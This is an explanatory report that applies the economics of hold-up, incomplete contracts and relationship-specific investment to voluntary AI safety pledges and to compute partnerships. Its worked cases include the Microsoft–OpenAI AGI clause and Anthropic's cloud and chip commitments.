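# Hold-up and renegotiation in voluntary AI safety commitments and compute partnerships

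## The pledges, contracts and parties involved

Hold-up occurs when one party to a long-term business relationship has spent money or effort that is worth much less outside it, and the other party uses that fact to obtain better terms than the first expected when it invested. Economists developed the idea by studying cases involving coal mines, power plants and car bodies. It also fits the AI industry, where a few companies buy computing power under contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars, sell to governments that can also regulate them, and publish promises about how they will keep their models safe.

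The same companies make the safety pledges and sign the compute contracts. A developer that has publicly promised to hold back a dangerous model may owe a cloud supplier billions whether or not it releases that model. The question is whether a safety commitment survives when someone gains leverage over the party that made it. Leverage here means the ability to make the other side worse off by refusing to continue dealing with it, or by continuing only on new terms.

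### Who needs what from whom

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train large AI models and sell access to them. They rely on others mostly for computing power, which takes very large numbers of specialised chips, housed in data centres that few developers own. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the competition and consumer-protection agency, examines three partnerships between cloud companies and developers. One of the cloud companies told FTC staff that the computing power available for training had become the main limit on the quality of results.

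The suppliers are chiefly the large cloud companies Microsoft, Amazon and Google. They want customers who commit to spending and a share in what those customers build. By January 2025, Microsoft had put $13.75 billion into OpenAI, while Amazon had put $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion into Anthropic. In return, the suppliers received equity, a share of revenue, rights to be consulted, exclusivity, and the use of the developers' models in their own products, to degrees that varied by deal. The developers also had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud. FTC staff saw this requirement as one way for an investor to limit its possible losses.

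The sums have since grown much larger. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. Its suppliers now include SpaceXAI, the AI arm of the rocket company SpaceX, and smaller firms such as Nscale and Lambda. Many of Anthropic's own customers, by contrast, can cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

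Governments want to use the most capable models and to know what malicious users could do with them. Developers want governments as customers and need the legal freedom to train and sell models. Suppliers need permits for data centres and export licences for some sales abroad.

These roles overlap, and a party with two roles can use its strength in one to get something it wants in the other. Google sells computing power to Anthropic, owns part of it and competes with it. One government office can be a developer's customer while another regulates it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its sale of shares to the public, describes a class of shares without ordinary voting rights whose holders are primarily "strategic business partners". Any influence these partners have over Anthropic must therefore come largely from contracts, computing capacity and money rather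 than votes.

### Three kinds of arrangement

A **safety pledge** is a public promise by an AI company about testing, safeguards or pausing that no law or contract obliges it to make. Companies began publishing such pledges as full written policies in September 2023. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, describes these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* as protocols for evaluating models for severe risks and reducing those risks through information security, safeguards on release and internal accountability. METR counted twelve companies that had published one.

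The broadest joint pledge dates from May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to the UK government, which announced the commitments with South Korea, the companies agreed to publish a framework for measuring risk, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and in the extreme case "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies, lists the document as proposed, not enacted.

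That last promise is less absolute than it sounds, because the company making it also sets the threshold, measures the risk and decides whether the threshold has been crossed. Under the wording in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, companies go ahead with a risky model only if "they assess" that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. They take advice from home governments on where to set the threshold, but only "as appropriate".

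A company can also change its own safety commitments. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that no outside body could object, demand a justification or impose consequences when Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for matching safeguards to its models' capabilities. No one has an obvious claim for breach of contract either, because the company made its promise to the public at large and received nothing in exchange.

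*The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (Wildeford, early 2025) describes how negligence law could give voluntary pledges some legal force. A court deciding whether a company took reasonable care often looks at what similar companies do. If most developers test for a certain danger because they have pledged to, a developer that skips the test may look careless. However, a negligence claim ordinarily needs an injured plaintiff, so nobody can use one simply to make a company keep its pledge. A claim may make the company pay after a disaster, and the prospect of paying may deter it from carelessness.

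A **compute partnership** is a long-term arrangement in which a cloud or chip supplier provides computing power to an AI company, often together with equity or licences. The two sides make promises to each other, so either can sue or go to arbitration. Changing the terms ordinarily requires renegotiation, in which both sides must consent to the change. Many such contracts contain a take-or-pay term, under which the buyer pays a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity.

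Economists call an agreement incomplete when it does not settle what each side must do in every situation that may arise. In practice, nearly all agreements are incomplete, even long commercial contracts. Nobody foresees some matters, and the parties can observe others but could not prove them to a judge. A term is verifiable only if a court or arbitrator could establish whether a party had kept it. A promise to deliver 10,000 chips by June meets this test, but a promise to "take safety seriously" does not.

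The right to decide whatever a contract leaves open is called a residual control right. The party that holds it has more bargaining power and gets a better deal later on, according to *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' popular account of that year's Nobel prize in economics.

**Government arrangements** take two legally very different forms. One is the procurement contract, in which an agency pays to use a model that the company supplies under agreed conditions. Both sides have legal remedies, but a government commonly keeps powers that a private customer lacks, such as the right in US federal contracts to end the deal for its own convenience. The dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic over limits on the military's use of Anthropic's models began with such a contract.

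In a voluntary testing agreement, a company lets a public body examine a model, often before release. According to Rost's account of the UK AI Security Institute, as of early 2026 the institute could not compel a company to disclose anything, require changes to a model or block its release. A company could withdraw access at any time, and no rule required anyone to tell Parliament or the public if it did.

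| Arrangement | Who promises, and to whom | Who may change the terms | Who could sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety pledge | Developer, to the public | The developer alone | Nobody for breach as such; injured people perhaps for negligence |
| Compute contract | Supplier and developer, to each other | Both together, unless the contract gives one side a right to decide | Either side |
| Government procurement contract | Company and agency, to each other | Both together, though the agency may keep special powers to change or end it | Either side, under the rules for public contracts |
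| Voluntary testing agreement | Developer, to a public testing body | Both together; the developer can also withdraw | Usually nobody |

The commercial contracts contain the firmest promises in the table, but these are between businesses and mostly concern money and capacity. A developer can unilaterally withdraw the promises that most directly concern public safety.

### The plant beside the customer

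Suppose a glassworks builds a plant beside a jam factory, the only large buyer of jars in the district. The two firms have agreed on a price that will repay the cost of the plant over some years. Once the plant is running, the jam factory asks to pay less. The owner of the glassworks can refuse, but would then have to truck the jars to distant buyers, and jars are cheap, fragile and bulky. The plant is of little use to anyone else, so the owner accepts the lower price as long as it still earns more than trucking would. The money already spent on the plant does not affect the decision, because the owner cannot recover it either way.

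A written contract gives the glassworks only limited protection. The jam factory may find fault with the colour of the glass, or notice that the agreement doesn't oblige it to order any particular number of jars.

Economists call the plant a relationship-specific investment, meaning money or effort that is worth more inside one relationship than in its next best use. The distant buyers are the glassworks' outside option, which is what a party gets if the bargaining fails and it leaves. The demand for a lower price is the hold-up. An exercise from MIT OpenCourseWare describes the same problem for a firm whose memory chips fit only one customer's machines. The two firms settle the price after the chip maker has invested, so the customer gets part of the benefit of any improvement. The exercise is to work out whether the chip maker will improve its chips at all.

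An owner who expects the buyer to demand a lower price for jars may build a smaller plant, build it elsewhere, or not build it at all. That is a larger loss than the lower price itself, which only moves money from one firm to another.

Either the seller or the buyer can hold up the other. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), the economist Oliver Hart gives the example of a power plant that locates next to a coal mine. The contract does not specify how much ash the coal may contain, so the mine can demand a high price for the cleaner coal that the plant turns out to need. An owner who foresees this might build midway between several mines instead and accept the extra freight costs. Hart's earlier paper, *Hold-up, Asset Ownership, and Reference Points*, shows how events can lead to hold-up even if neither party planned it. The seller has reason to threaten when the goods become unusually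 valuable, and the buyer does when they become unusually cheap to produce.

A smaller party can have the stronger bargaining position. For example, a small mine can demand better terms from a large utility that has no other supplier. The background paper on the 2009 Nobel Prize in economics, explaining Oliver Williamson's theory of the firm, traces mutual dependence largely to how readily the parties can use their assets outside the relationship.

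The term "hold-up" is older than the theory. According to *The holdup game* (2020), William du Pont used it in 1934 when a group of brothers threatened to leave General Motors together, which he called "almost a hold up". The economist Victor Goldberg brought the term into its modern use in 1976.

### How a safety commitment can fail

The jam factory wanted money, but a party with leverage can ask for anything the other side controls, including a developer's safety practices. A supplier or a government could press for an earlier release, shorter testing, or a use of the model that the developer had excluded.

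The pledge creates no such leverage, since it has no other party who could threaten to withdraw. The pressure has to come from another contract, where a supplier with no part in the pledge may control capacity that the developer cannot replace in time. The FTC staff found that the partnerships could make it harder for developers to change suppliers, because of contractual commitments and for technical reasons. Their concerns were about competition: access to computing power and talent, the cost of switching, and the flow of sensitive information. These findings are evidence that developers depend on their suppliers, but only particular cases can show whether anyone has used that dependence to weaken a safeguard.

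When a partner forces a developer to change a safety commitment, the developer would have kept that commitment with a better outside option. This is hold-up applied to safety, and the obvious protection is to depend less on any one partner.

A company that makes a pledge can also change its own mind, with no partner involved. Wildeford's example is Google, which announced in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance and removed that commitment in 2025, citing competition and the geopolitical situation. Such competition can create strong pressure. If careful companies lose customers to careless ones, each has a reason to relax, even if all of them would prefer that everybody stayed careful. But a rival has no contract to withhold, so having five interchangeable suppliers would not reduce this pressure on a developer. Protecting a pledge from the developer's own change of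 mind would require taking at least part of the decision out of its hands.

The remaining possibility is that both sides agree to drop the term. That would be reassuring in the jar trade, where two firms that freely rewrite their contract presumably both expect to gain, but a safety term mostly protects outsiders. If a developer and its supplier both earn more from an early release, they can agree to delete a testing requirement, and neither will sue the other over it. Even a contract that is perfectly enforceable between its parties does not protect the public from such a change, unless someone outside the contract must also agree to it.

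These can be hard to tell apart from the outside because all of them may result in a revised document with a paragraph of reasons. Those reasons may be misleading, since a company may present a concession to a partner as its own judgement, or blame pressure for a change it wanted anyway. The useful test is whether the company would have made the same change if the partner had had nothing to withhold. Outsiders can seldom be certain, though the timing of the change and the alternatives the company had give some indication.

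Some revisions are reasonable. Companies set their first thresholds with little experience of the models those thresholds would cover, and probably put some of them in the wrong place. Wildeford allows that even Google's reversal may have been merited, which would make it an example of the benefits of flexibility in voluntary commitments. In this report, a commitment fails when its protection is reduced and no new information about the risk explains the change.

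## Incomplete contracts: why agreements leave gaps

To leave no gaps, the contract between the glassworks and the jam factory would have to list everything that could happen and specify what each firm must do in each case. Economists call such a contract a complete contingent contract.

Even a contract that looks complete can have gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties probably did not mean that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas. Their paper applies the theory to a different question, how to design the reward functions that score outcomes for an AI system. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, calls a contract incomplete if its terms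 depend less on how events turn out than the parties might like.

A contract can be incomplete without being vague. A contract for 10,000 jars a month at a fixed price, with no term covering a fire at the factory, is precise but incomplete. If the contract instead required jars "of good quality", it would be vague, because two honest people could disagree about whether a jar qualifies. Courts can often enforce both kinds of contract by filling the gap or interpreting the vague term. But a safety pledge to test every model for exactly 90 days before release, whatever happens, would be unenforceable even though it is precise and has no gaps.

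### Four causes of incompleteness

Some gaps exist because nobody foresaw an event. Two firms that signed a ten-year contract for glass jars before plastic ones existed would have had no reason to include a term about plastic. Maskin suggests there may be too many possibilities to think about.

Parties leave other gaps because filling them is expensive. Lawyers charge for their time, and each added term gives the parties something more to prove or dispute later. If an event is unlikely, it can be cheaper to wait and argue about it only if it happens. Maskin acknowledges this cause but sets it aside because economists have no agreed way to measure the cost of writing a term.

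A third cause is that some facts are observable to the parties but not verifiable by a court. Suppose the glassworks starts cooling its jars too quickly, which makes them brittle. Both firms know this, but a judge sees only broken jars, which could have broken for many other reasons. Hart and Moore (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, trace incompleteness to this problem in particular. They argue that the parties may be unable to describe events in enough detail for a court to tell later which ones occurred.

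Finally, parties sometimes leave a gap on purpose. They may expect to know more later and prefer to renegotiate then or let an arbitrator decide. A glassworks that knows its furnace is failing may avoid proposing a term about furnace failure because the proposal would reveal the problem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also list "strategic ambiguity", in which the parties leave out a term they could have written because they cannot write a related one. For example, the jam factory cannot write an enforceable term requiring careful cooling, so it might leave the number of jars open and order fewer if they start to break.

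### Whether a cleverer contract could close the gaps

In the 1990s, economists argued about whether the inability to describe the future matters. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, pointed to a tension in the standard models, which assume that the parties cannot describe future events but can work out how much they are likely to earn from an investment. Maskin and Tirole argued that parties who can forecast their payoffs can write a contract about payoffs and fill in the physical details later. Under certain conditions, such a contract leaves them no worse off than if they could have described every event in advance.

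Maskin's later paper shows how this could work, and the two firms can stand in for the parties in that model. The glassworks spends an amount *e*₁ on developing a new jar that nobody can yet describe. The more it spends, the greater the jar's value *v* to the jam factory. The jam factory spends *e*₂ on moulds that reduce the glassworks' production cost *c*. Once the jar exists, both firms know *v* and *c*, but a court knows neither. The contract therefore has the jam factory announce the value and the glassworks announce the cost, and sets the price at

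*p* = *v* + *c* + *k*

where *k* is a constant, here a negative number, that the firms chose at the start so that both would profit. If both announcements are true, the glassworks ends up with *p* − *c* − *e*₁, which equals *v* + *k* − *e*₁. It receives every extra dollar of value that its development work creates. The jam factory ends up with *v* − *p* − *e*₂, or −*c* − *k* − *e*₂, so it keeps every dollar of cost that its moulds save. Each firm therefore has reason to invest the efficient amount.

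The jam factory can lower the price by lying about *v*. Suppose the jar is worth $10 to it and it announces $6. The glassworks may then challenge the announcement. If it does, the jam factory must pay it a fine, say $5, and then choose whether to buy the jar for $8. A jam factory that really valued the jar at $6 would refuse, but one that values it at $10 gains $2 by buying, which exposes the lie. If the jam factory refuses, the challenge fails and the glassworks must pay double the fine, $10. The glassworks therefore challenges only false announcements, and the jam factory, expecting this, tells the truth. The same procedure, with the roles reversed, keeps the glassworks honest about its cost.

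Renegotiation can undo this arrangement. The $10 penalty has to go to an outsider, since the jam factory would otherwise refuse the jar to collect the money. But once the penalty is due, both firms would rather share the $10 than give it away. If the jam factory expects to get half, refusing the jar brings it $5, more than the $2 it gains by buying. It can therefore lie about the value and then defeat a justified challenge by refusing the jar.

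Hart and Moore (1999), in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, replied to Maskin and Tirole with a model meant to give incomplete contracts a rigorous basis. Ilya Segal published a related model the same year. According to Maskin, there are so many possible situations in both models that, once the parties can renegotiate, even the best mechanism leaves them no better off than having no contract.

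Maskin and Tirole think that determined parties could find ways to stop themselves from renegotiating. Maskin adds that a random penalty would work even if they could not. The glassworks would pay the jam factory a large sum if a coin came up heads and receive the same sum if it came up tails. The jam factory would gain nothing on average by making a challenge fail, but the glassworks would still want to avoid the toss. This works only if the firms dislike risk. Maskin also concedes that the contract is a teaching device unlike contracts used in practice, and that real parties may not be able to forecast their payoffs as well as it requires.

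A more important requirement for AI contracts is that the parties agree about what has happened, because the mechanism can only make them report what they both know.

### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

From 2019 until April 2026, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). The parties foresaw this event and defined it in their 2019 contract, which became public as an exhibit in a court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, their definition was "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

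That definition is ambiguous. "Most" work could mean most jobs, most hours or most wages, and a system might do better work than people but cost more. When OpenAI announced the partnership, it described AGI differently, as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one human. A system could meet that description by excelling at physics, law and medicine and still be unable to do most paid work, much of which is physical.

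The parties dealt with the vagueness by naming someone to decide. According to OpenAI's account of its structure, quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*, OpenAI's board would determine when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms excluded AGI. This was meant to keep a company like Microsoft from misusing AGI. The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the provision in 2019 because industry insiders regarded AGI as a fantasy.

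A later agreement, from 2023, included a financial test. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, cites press reports that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the older definition. Profits are easier to prove than intelligence because an auditor can count them, but the reported test was whether the systems could earn that much, which is still a matter of judgement.

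By 2025, Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they could soon declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Microsoft rift hinges on how smart AI can get*. Some OpenAI executives had reportedly come to see the clause as a way to get a better contract. The Decoder reported in June 2025 that Microsoft was withholding its approval of OpenAI's corporate restructuring because it wanted the clause removed.

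The companies compromised in October 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Some of Microsoft's rights would still end at AGI, while others now had fixed dates (OpenAI, 2025). The companies replaced most of the remaining AGI conditions in a further amendment, announced in April 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

| Microsoft's right | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
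|---|---|---|
| Licence to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of its rights to OpenAI's technology | Until AGI | Ended |
| Exclusive hosting of the interface through which other software uses OpenAI's models | Until AGI | Ended |
| Access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
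| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

The panel made the trigger easier to enforce because a court would only have to decide whether the panel had declared a system AGI, which is simpler than deciding whether it was AGI. The panel also stopped OpenAI from ending Microsoft's rights on its own, which mattered because a declaration could free OpenAI from sharing its revenue. But the experts would still have had to interpret the definition, and the companies did not disclose who the experts would be or what criteria they would use. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* notes that Altman and Nadella made clear in a joint podcast that they did not agree on a definition.

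On February 27, 2026, as OpenAI announced new funding and partners, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement to reassure people that their arrangement still stood. Microsoft's copy includes the sentence "AGI definition and processes are unchanged." Two months later, the clause was gone. The April announcement does not mention AGI, and it provides that OpenAI's payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took those words to mean that the clause no longer applied, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported its removal.

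Of the four causes of incompleteness, the clause mainly illustrates the lack of verifiability. The parties had foreseen AGI, and drafting a few more pages would have cost little compared with the sums at stake. They may have kept the definition loose on purpose, but there is no public evidence of that. They lacked a test whose result both would have to accept. This problem was worse than in the standard theory, where the parties agree on the facts and only the court cannot verify them. Altman and Nadella knew the same models and still disagreed about how near AGI was, so a mechanism like Maskin's could not have settled the matter.

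The launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026 showed what a dispute might have looked like. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". When asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that Brockman's statement did not specify a definition, test or threshold.

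Naming a test in the contract might not have been enough either. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which AI agents must work out the aims of unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. If the contract had set an 80% threshold, each company could have cited a result in its favour.

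A date isn't open to that argument, and neither company can bring 2032 forward by declaration. But the date doesn't depend on what OpenAI has built. The 2019 safeguard was meant to exclude any system that qualified as AGI from Microsoft's licence, whereas Microsoft now keeps its licence through 2032 however capable the models become. The new terms are easier to enforce, but by Maskin's definition they are less complete for anyone who still wanted that protection.

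## Investments that lock the parties together

How much a party can demand when a contract has a gap depends on how much the other side would lose by leaving. Economists have a way of measuring that loss.

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, illustrated the problem with a printing press. The owner rents the press to a publisher for $5,500 a day and spends $1,500 a day running it. Moving it elsewhere would bring in the equivalent of $1,000 a day. The owner therefore earns a surplus, or quasi-rent, of $3,000 a day over the minimum needed to keep the press where it is. The publisher could not take all of this, because a second publisher would pay $3,500 a day to use the press at the same site. But if the first publisher cut its offer to just over $3,500, the owner would do best to accept, so the most the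 publisher can extract is the $2,000 difference, called the appropriable quasi-rent. Without the second publisher, it could extract up to the full $3,000.

None of that money is excess profit. The purchase price of the press works out to $4,000 a day, so the owner only breaks even at $5,500.

The same reasoning applies to a data centre that earns 100 a year from its current tenant and would earn 70 from the next best one. Its appropriable quasi-rent is 30 a year. If replacing the capacity would cost the tenant 130 a year, including the cost of moving its work, the landlord could raise the rent to almost 130 before the tenant left. Any rent between 70 and 130 is better for both than separating. At a rent of 100 they are equally locked in, since each would lose 30 a year by separating. If a replacement cost only 110, the tenant would lose just 10, so the landlord would be more locked in.

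These losses mostly arise after the parties sign. Many suppliers may compete for a contract, but once the winner has invested in serving the customer, neither can replace the other as easily. Tadelis and Williamson (2012), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, call this change the "Fundamental Transformation". They also list types of asset specificity, including site, physical, human, dedicated and temporal.

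### How AI investments become specific

Site specificity comes from location, as with the power plant beside the coal mine. Location ties a data centre to its tenant less tightly than it ties the plant to the mine, because data travels cheaply and another developer could use the building from far away. The developer may have more to lose than the building's owner, since it cannot take the power connection with it. If new connections take years to arrange, a developer that leaves may have no other site to move to.

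Physical specificity comes from the design of the equipment. Google and Amazon rent out their own AI chips, called TPUs and Trainium, alongside the more widely used chips from Nvidia. Engineers adapt a developer's software to each type of chip to improve performance, and some of that work has no value on another design. Tadelis and Williamson point out that firms can choose less specific designs if they accept some loss in performance. Anthropic has spread its computing across all three types of chip, which the investment firm InterCapital describes as "genuine supply optionality", but software that can run elsewhere helps only if another supplier has chips to spare.

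People's knowledge can also become specific to one partner without anyone planning it. Engineers who spend a year running large training jobs on one supplier's machines learn how those machines fail and whom to call, and part of that knowledge is useless with another supplier.

A model installed on a classified government network involves both human and physical specificity. The agency has to approve the model, connect it to other systems and train staff to use it. Switching to another model would mean repeating much of that work, so here the customer has a reason to stay.

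Dedicated assets are general-purpose capacity that a supplier would not have built without one large customer. The classic example is Fisher Body, which greatly expanded its capacity to make car bodies for General Motors in 1919. According to *Asset specificity and holdups* (Klein, 2009), the tools and dies for those bodies were even more specific to General Motors, which bought and owned them, so Fisher had no money at risk there. To protect Fisher's investment in its plants, General Motors agreed to buy all its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years. General Motors could then no longer threaten to go elsewhere, but it also had no other supplier when Fisher demanded better terms in 1922.

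Timing can lock parties together even when the equipment is ordinary. Klein and colleagues observe that newspapers generally own their presses and book publishers generally do not. A book can wait a few weeks for a press in another city, but a newspaper that misses a day loses that day's sales. An outside owner of a newspaper's press could threaten to remove it, even illegally, because the newspaper would lose sales before a court could act. A developer answering customers' requests every second is in much the same position as the newspaper. Training a new model is more like printing a book, although a developer racing its rivals may not feel able to wait.

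### What Anthropic has agreed to pay

Anthropic's amended share offering filing of November 2, 2026 shows how much of this risk the company has taken on, listing minimum payments to three cloud companies under take-or-pay terms. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the details.

| Supplier | Minimum payment | Period | When Anthropic may end the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
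| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google commits a serious breach and does not correct it |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon commits a serious breach and does not correct it |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | If Microsoft commits a serious breach and does not correct it; also for any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |

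If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, with some adjustments and exceptions. By contrast, either Anthropic or SpaceXAI can end their lease on 90 days' notice after an initial period.

The minimums grew while Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that a confidential draft seen by Reuters in September had put them at $111.1 billion for Google and $31.4 billion for Microsoft. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic also expects to spend $125 billion to $150 billion on further TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031. That estimate depends on delivery, pricing and other conditions, and Anthropic left it out of its table of obligations.

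By November 10, Anthropic's total purchase and lease obligations had reached $900.9 billion. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half of the total is estimated payments on leases that had not started by September 30, rather than firm debt. Anthropic can terminate some of those leases, and others depend on the landlord obtaining financing or permits, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026).

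The chip leases involving Broadcom, which designs and supplies chips, bind both sides more tightly. The September draft put them at about $161.2 billion and said that neither party could cancel except after a default. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent in notes, which are promises to pay later, and Anthropic can use the notes only for this rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period". Each quarter, Anthropic adds the interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash.

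In June, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a separate way to finance chips, a reported $36 billion deal in which a company set up for the purpose would buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. For the safer portions of the debt, Broadcom would support the chips' residual value, meaning what they are worth when the lease ends. That value depends on the next best user, so lenders would need Broadcom's support less if they were confident of finding one.

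Google and Amazon both finance Anthropic and supply it with computing power, so they could withhold money as well as computing power. Zinner reports that Google agreed to provide up to $20 billion beyond the shares it bought under a March agreement, subject to revenue targets and to conditions in certain computing contracts. A further $15 billion from Amazon becomes available in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic meets milestones for computing capacity. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older loans to Anthropic. When they fall due, Amazon may deduct the money from what it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements.

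Few of Anthropic's customers have made comparable commitments. Kahn reports that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. The company has been offering discounts to customers who commit to multi-year minimums, but in June it had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. It has time to adjust, since it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, nearly twice what falls due over the following year.

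The payments could still affect a decision about safety. Spread evenly, the three cloud minimums come to roughly $34 billion a year, or $8.5 billion per quarter. If Anthropic held back a new model for three months, it would still owe that money. Its older models would continue to earn revenue, but customers could leave for a rival's newer one. This would make a delay more expensive even if no supplier threatened anything, so it is not hold-up. But if a supplier did make a threat, Anthropic would already have large bills due.

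### What OpenAI has agreed to pay

The public knows much less about OpenAI's contracts because the company has not published a comparable filing. OpenAI has promised about $300 billion to Oracle for Stargate data centres and $250 billion to Microsoft for its Azure cloud, according to AIStockWire, which compiles suppliers' filings and company announcements. Those documents do not show whether OpenAI can cancel either contract.

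For Anthropic, by contrast, AIStockWire classifies $441.7 billion of contracts as non-cancelable. OpenAI's contracts may contain equally strict terms, so this doesn't show that Anthropic has less freedom than OpenAI. The figures also combine minimum payments with upper limits on spending, so Oracle may not be able to demand the full $300 billion.

AIStockWire lists roughly $300 billion in AI commitments for Oracle, all from OpenAI, and $248 billion for Amazon, split between OpenAI and Anthropic. Oracle has other cloud customers, but its largest AI commitment depends on one company's ability to pay. If Oracle builds to meet that commitment, much of what it builds will be dedicated assets, as Fisher Body's plants were.

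### Specificity and scarcity

A supplier can have leverage without any specific investment. In the data centre example, suppose chips become scarce and other tenants offer 120 a year for the space. At the current rent of 100, the landlord would no longer lose anything if its tenant left, so the appropriable quasi-rent has disappeared. But if the tenant would now have to pay 160 for a replacement, the landlord can demand up to 60 more when the lease ends, even if the building and chips are generic.

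Klein and colleagues use extreme cases to distinguish appropriable quasi-rents from monopoly rents. An asset that is very costly to move can produce an appropriable quasi-rent even in a market open to anyone. A freely transferable asset produces no such quasi-rent, but it can still earn a monopoly rent if something prevents competitors from adding more of the same asset.

Scarcity can end when suppliers build more capacity, but software written for one chip remains specific to it however many chips there are. A developer can reduce this specificity by making its software portable, though that does not increase the supply of chips. To protect itself from scarcity, it can reserve capacity early, at the risk of paying for capacity it turns out not to need.

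Anthropic has been buying computing capacity in a scarce market. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reports that the company scrambled for cloud deals after demand for its products took it by surprise. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026, and that this cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. Some of that difference would exist in an ordinary market, because suppliers risk having idle machines when a short rental ends. But a company that pays a large premium for billions of dollars of capacity probably has few cheaper alternatives.

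The resale and rental of older chips is a more direct test of whether a supplier's investment is specific to one customer, because the investment is less specific if the supplier can easily find another. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026) reports that Oracle said in September it was renewing contracts for four-year-old chips at 20% above the original price. This suggests that chips can keep their value for longer than one contract. It is weaker evidence that suppliers can find new customers for them, since a customer who renews may be paying to avoid the trouble of moving. Oracle also has an interest in reporting strong demand.

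Microsoft made the opposite choice when it declined to renew a rental of Oracle capacity that used older Nvidia chips. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the equipment no longer met Microsoft's specifications. So even widely used chips can become unsuitable for a particular customer. Measuring Oracle's loss would require knowing the rent it got from the next user. If that rent was as high as Microsoft's, the capacity was generic and Oracle lost little beyond the rent for the time between tenants.

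Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, expects the large cloud providers to face little contract risk in the near term. Companies that mainly rent out computing power could be more exposed if the shortage of it eases, according to EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026), because they rely on expensive financing and continued demand for leased capacity. During a shortage, a supplier may therefore not realize how specific its investment is to one customer until other customers stop bidding for the capacity.

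### Who is more locked in

In most of these relationships, the supplier's own money is at risk while it is building, and the customer may not yet depend on the capacity. Once the customer starts using the capacity, an interruption would hurt both sides. The estimates below are based on the published terms and on how easily each side could find another partner, since no outsider knows what the companies would lose.

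Anthropic is probably more locked in than Google. Google can use the TPUs for its own models or rent them to others, while Anthropic must make its minimum payments and, if it left, would have to replace a very large amount of capacity during a shortage. Each delivery makes Anthropic more dependent, because more customers and software will rely on that capacity.

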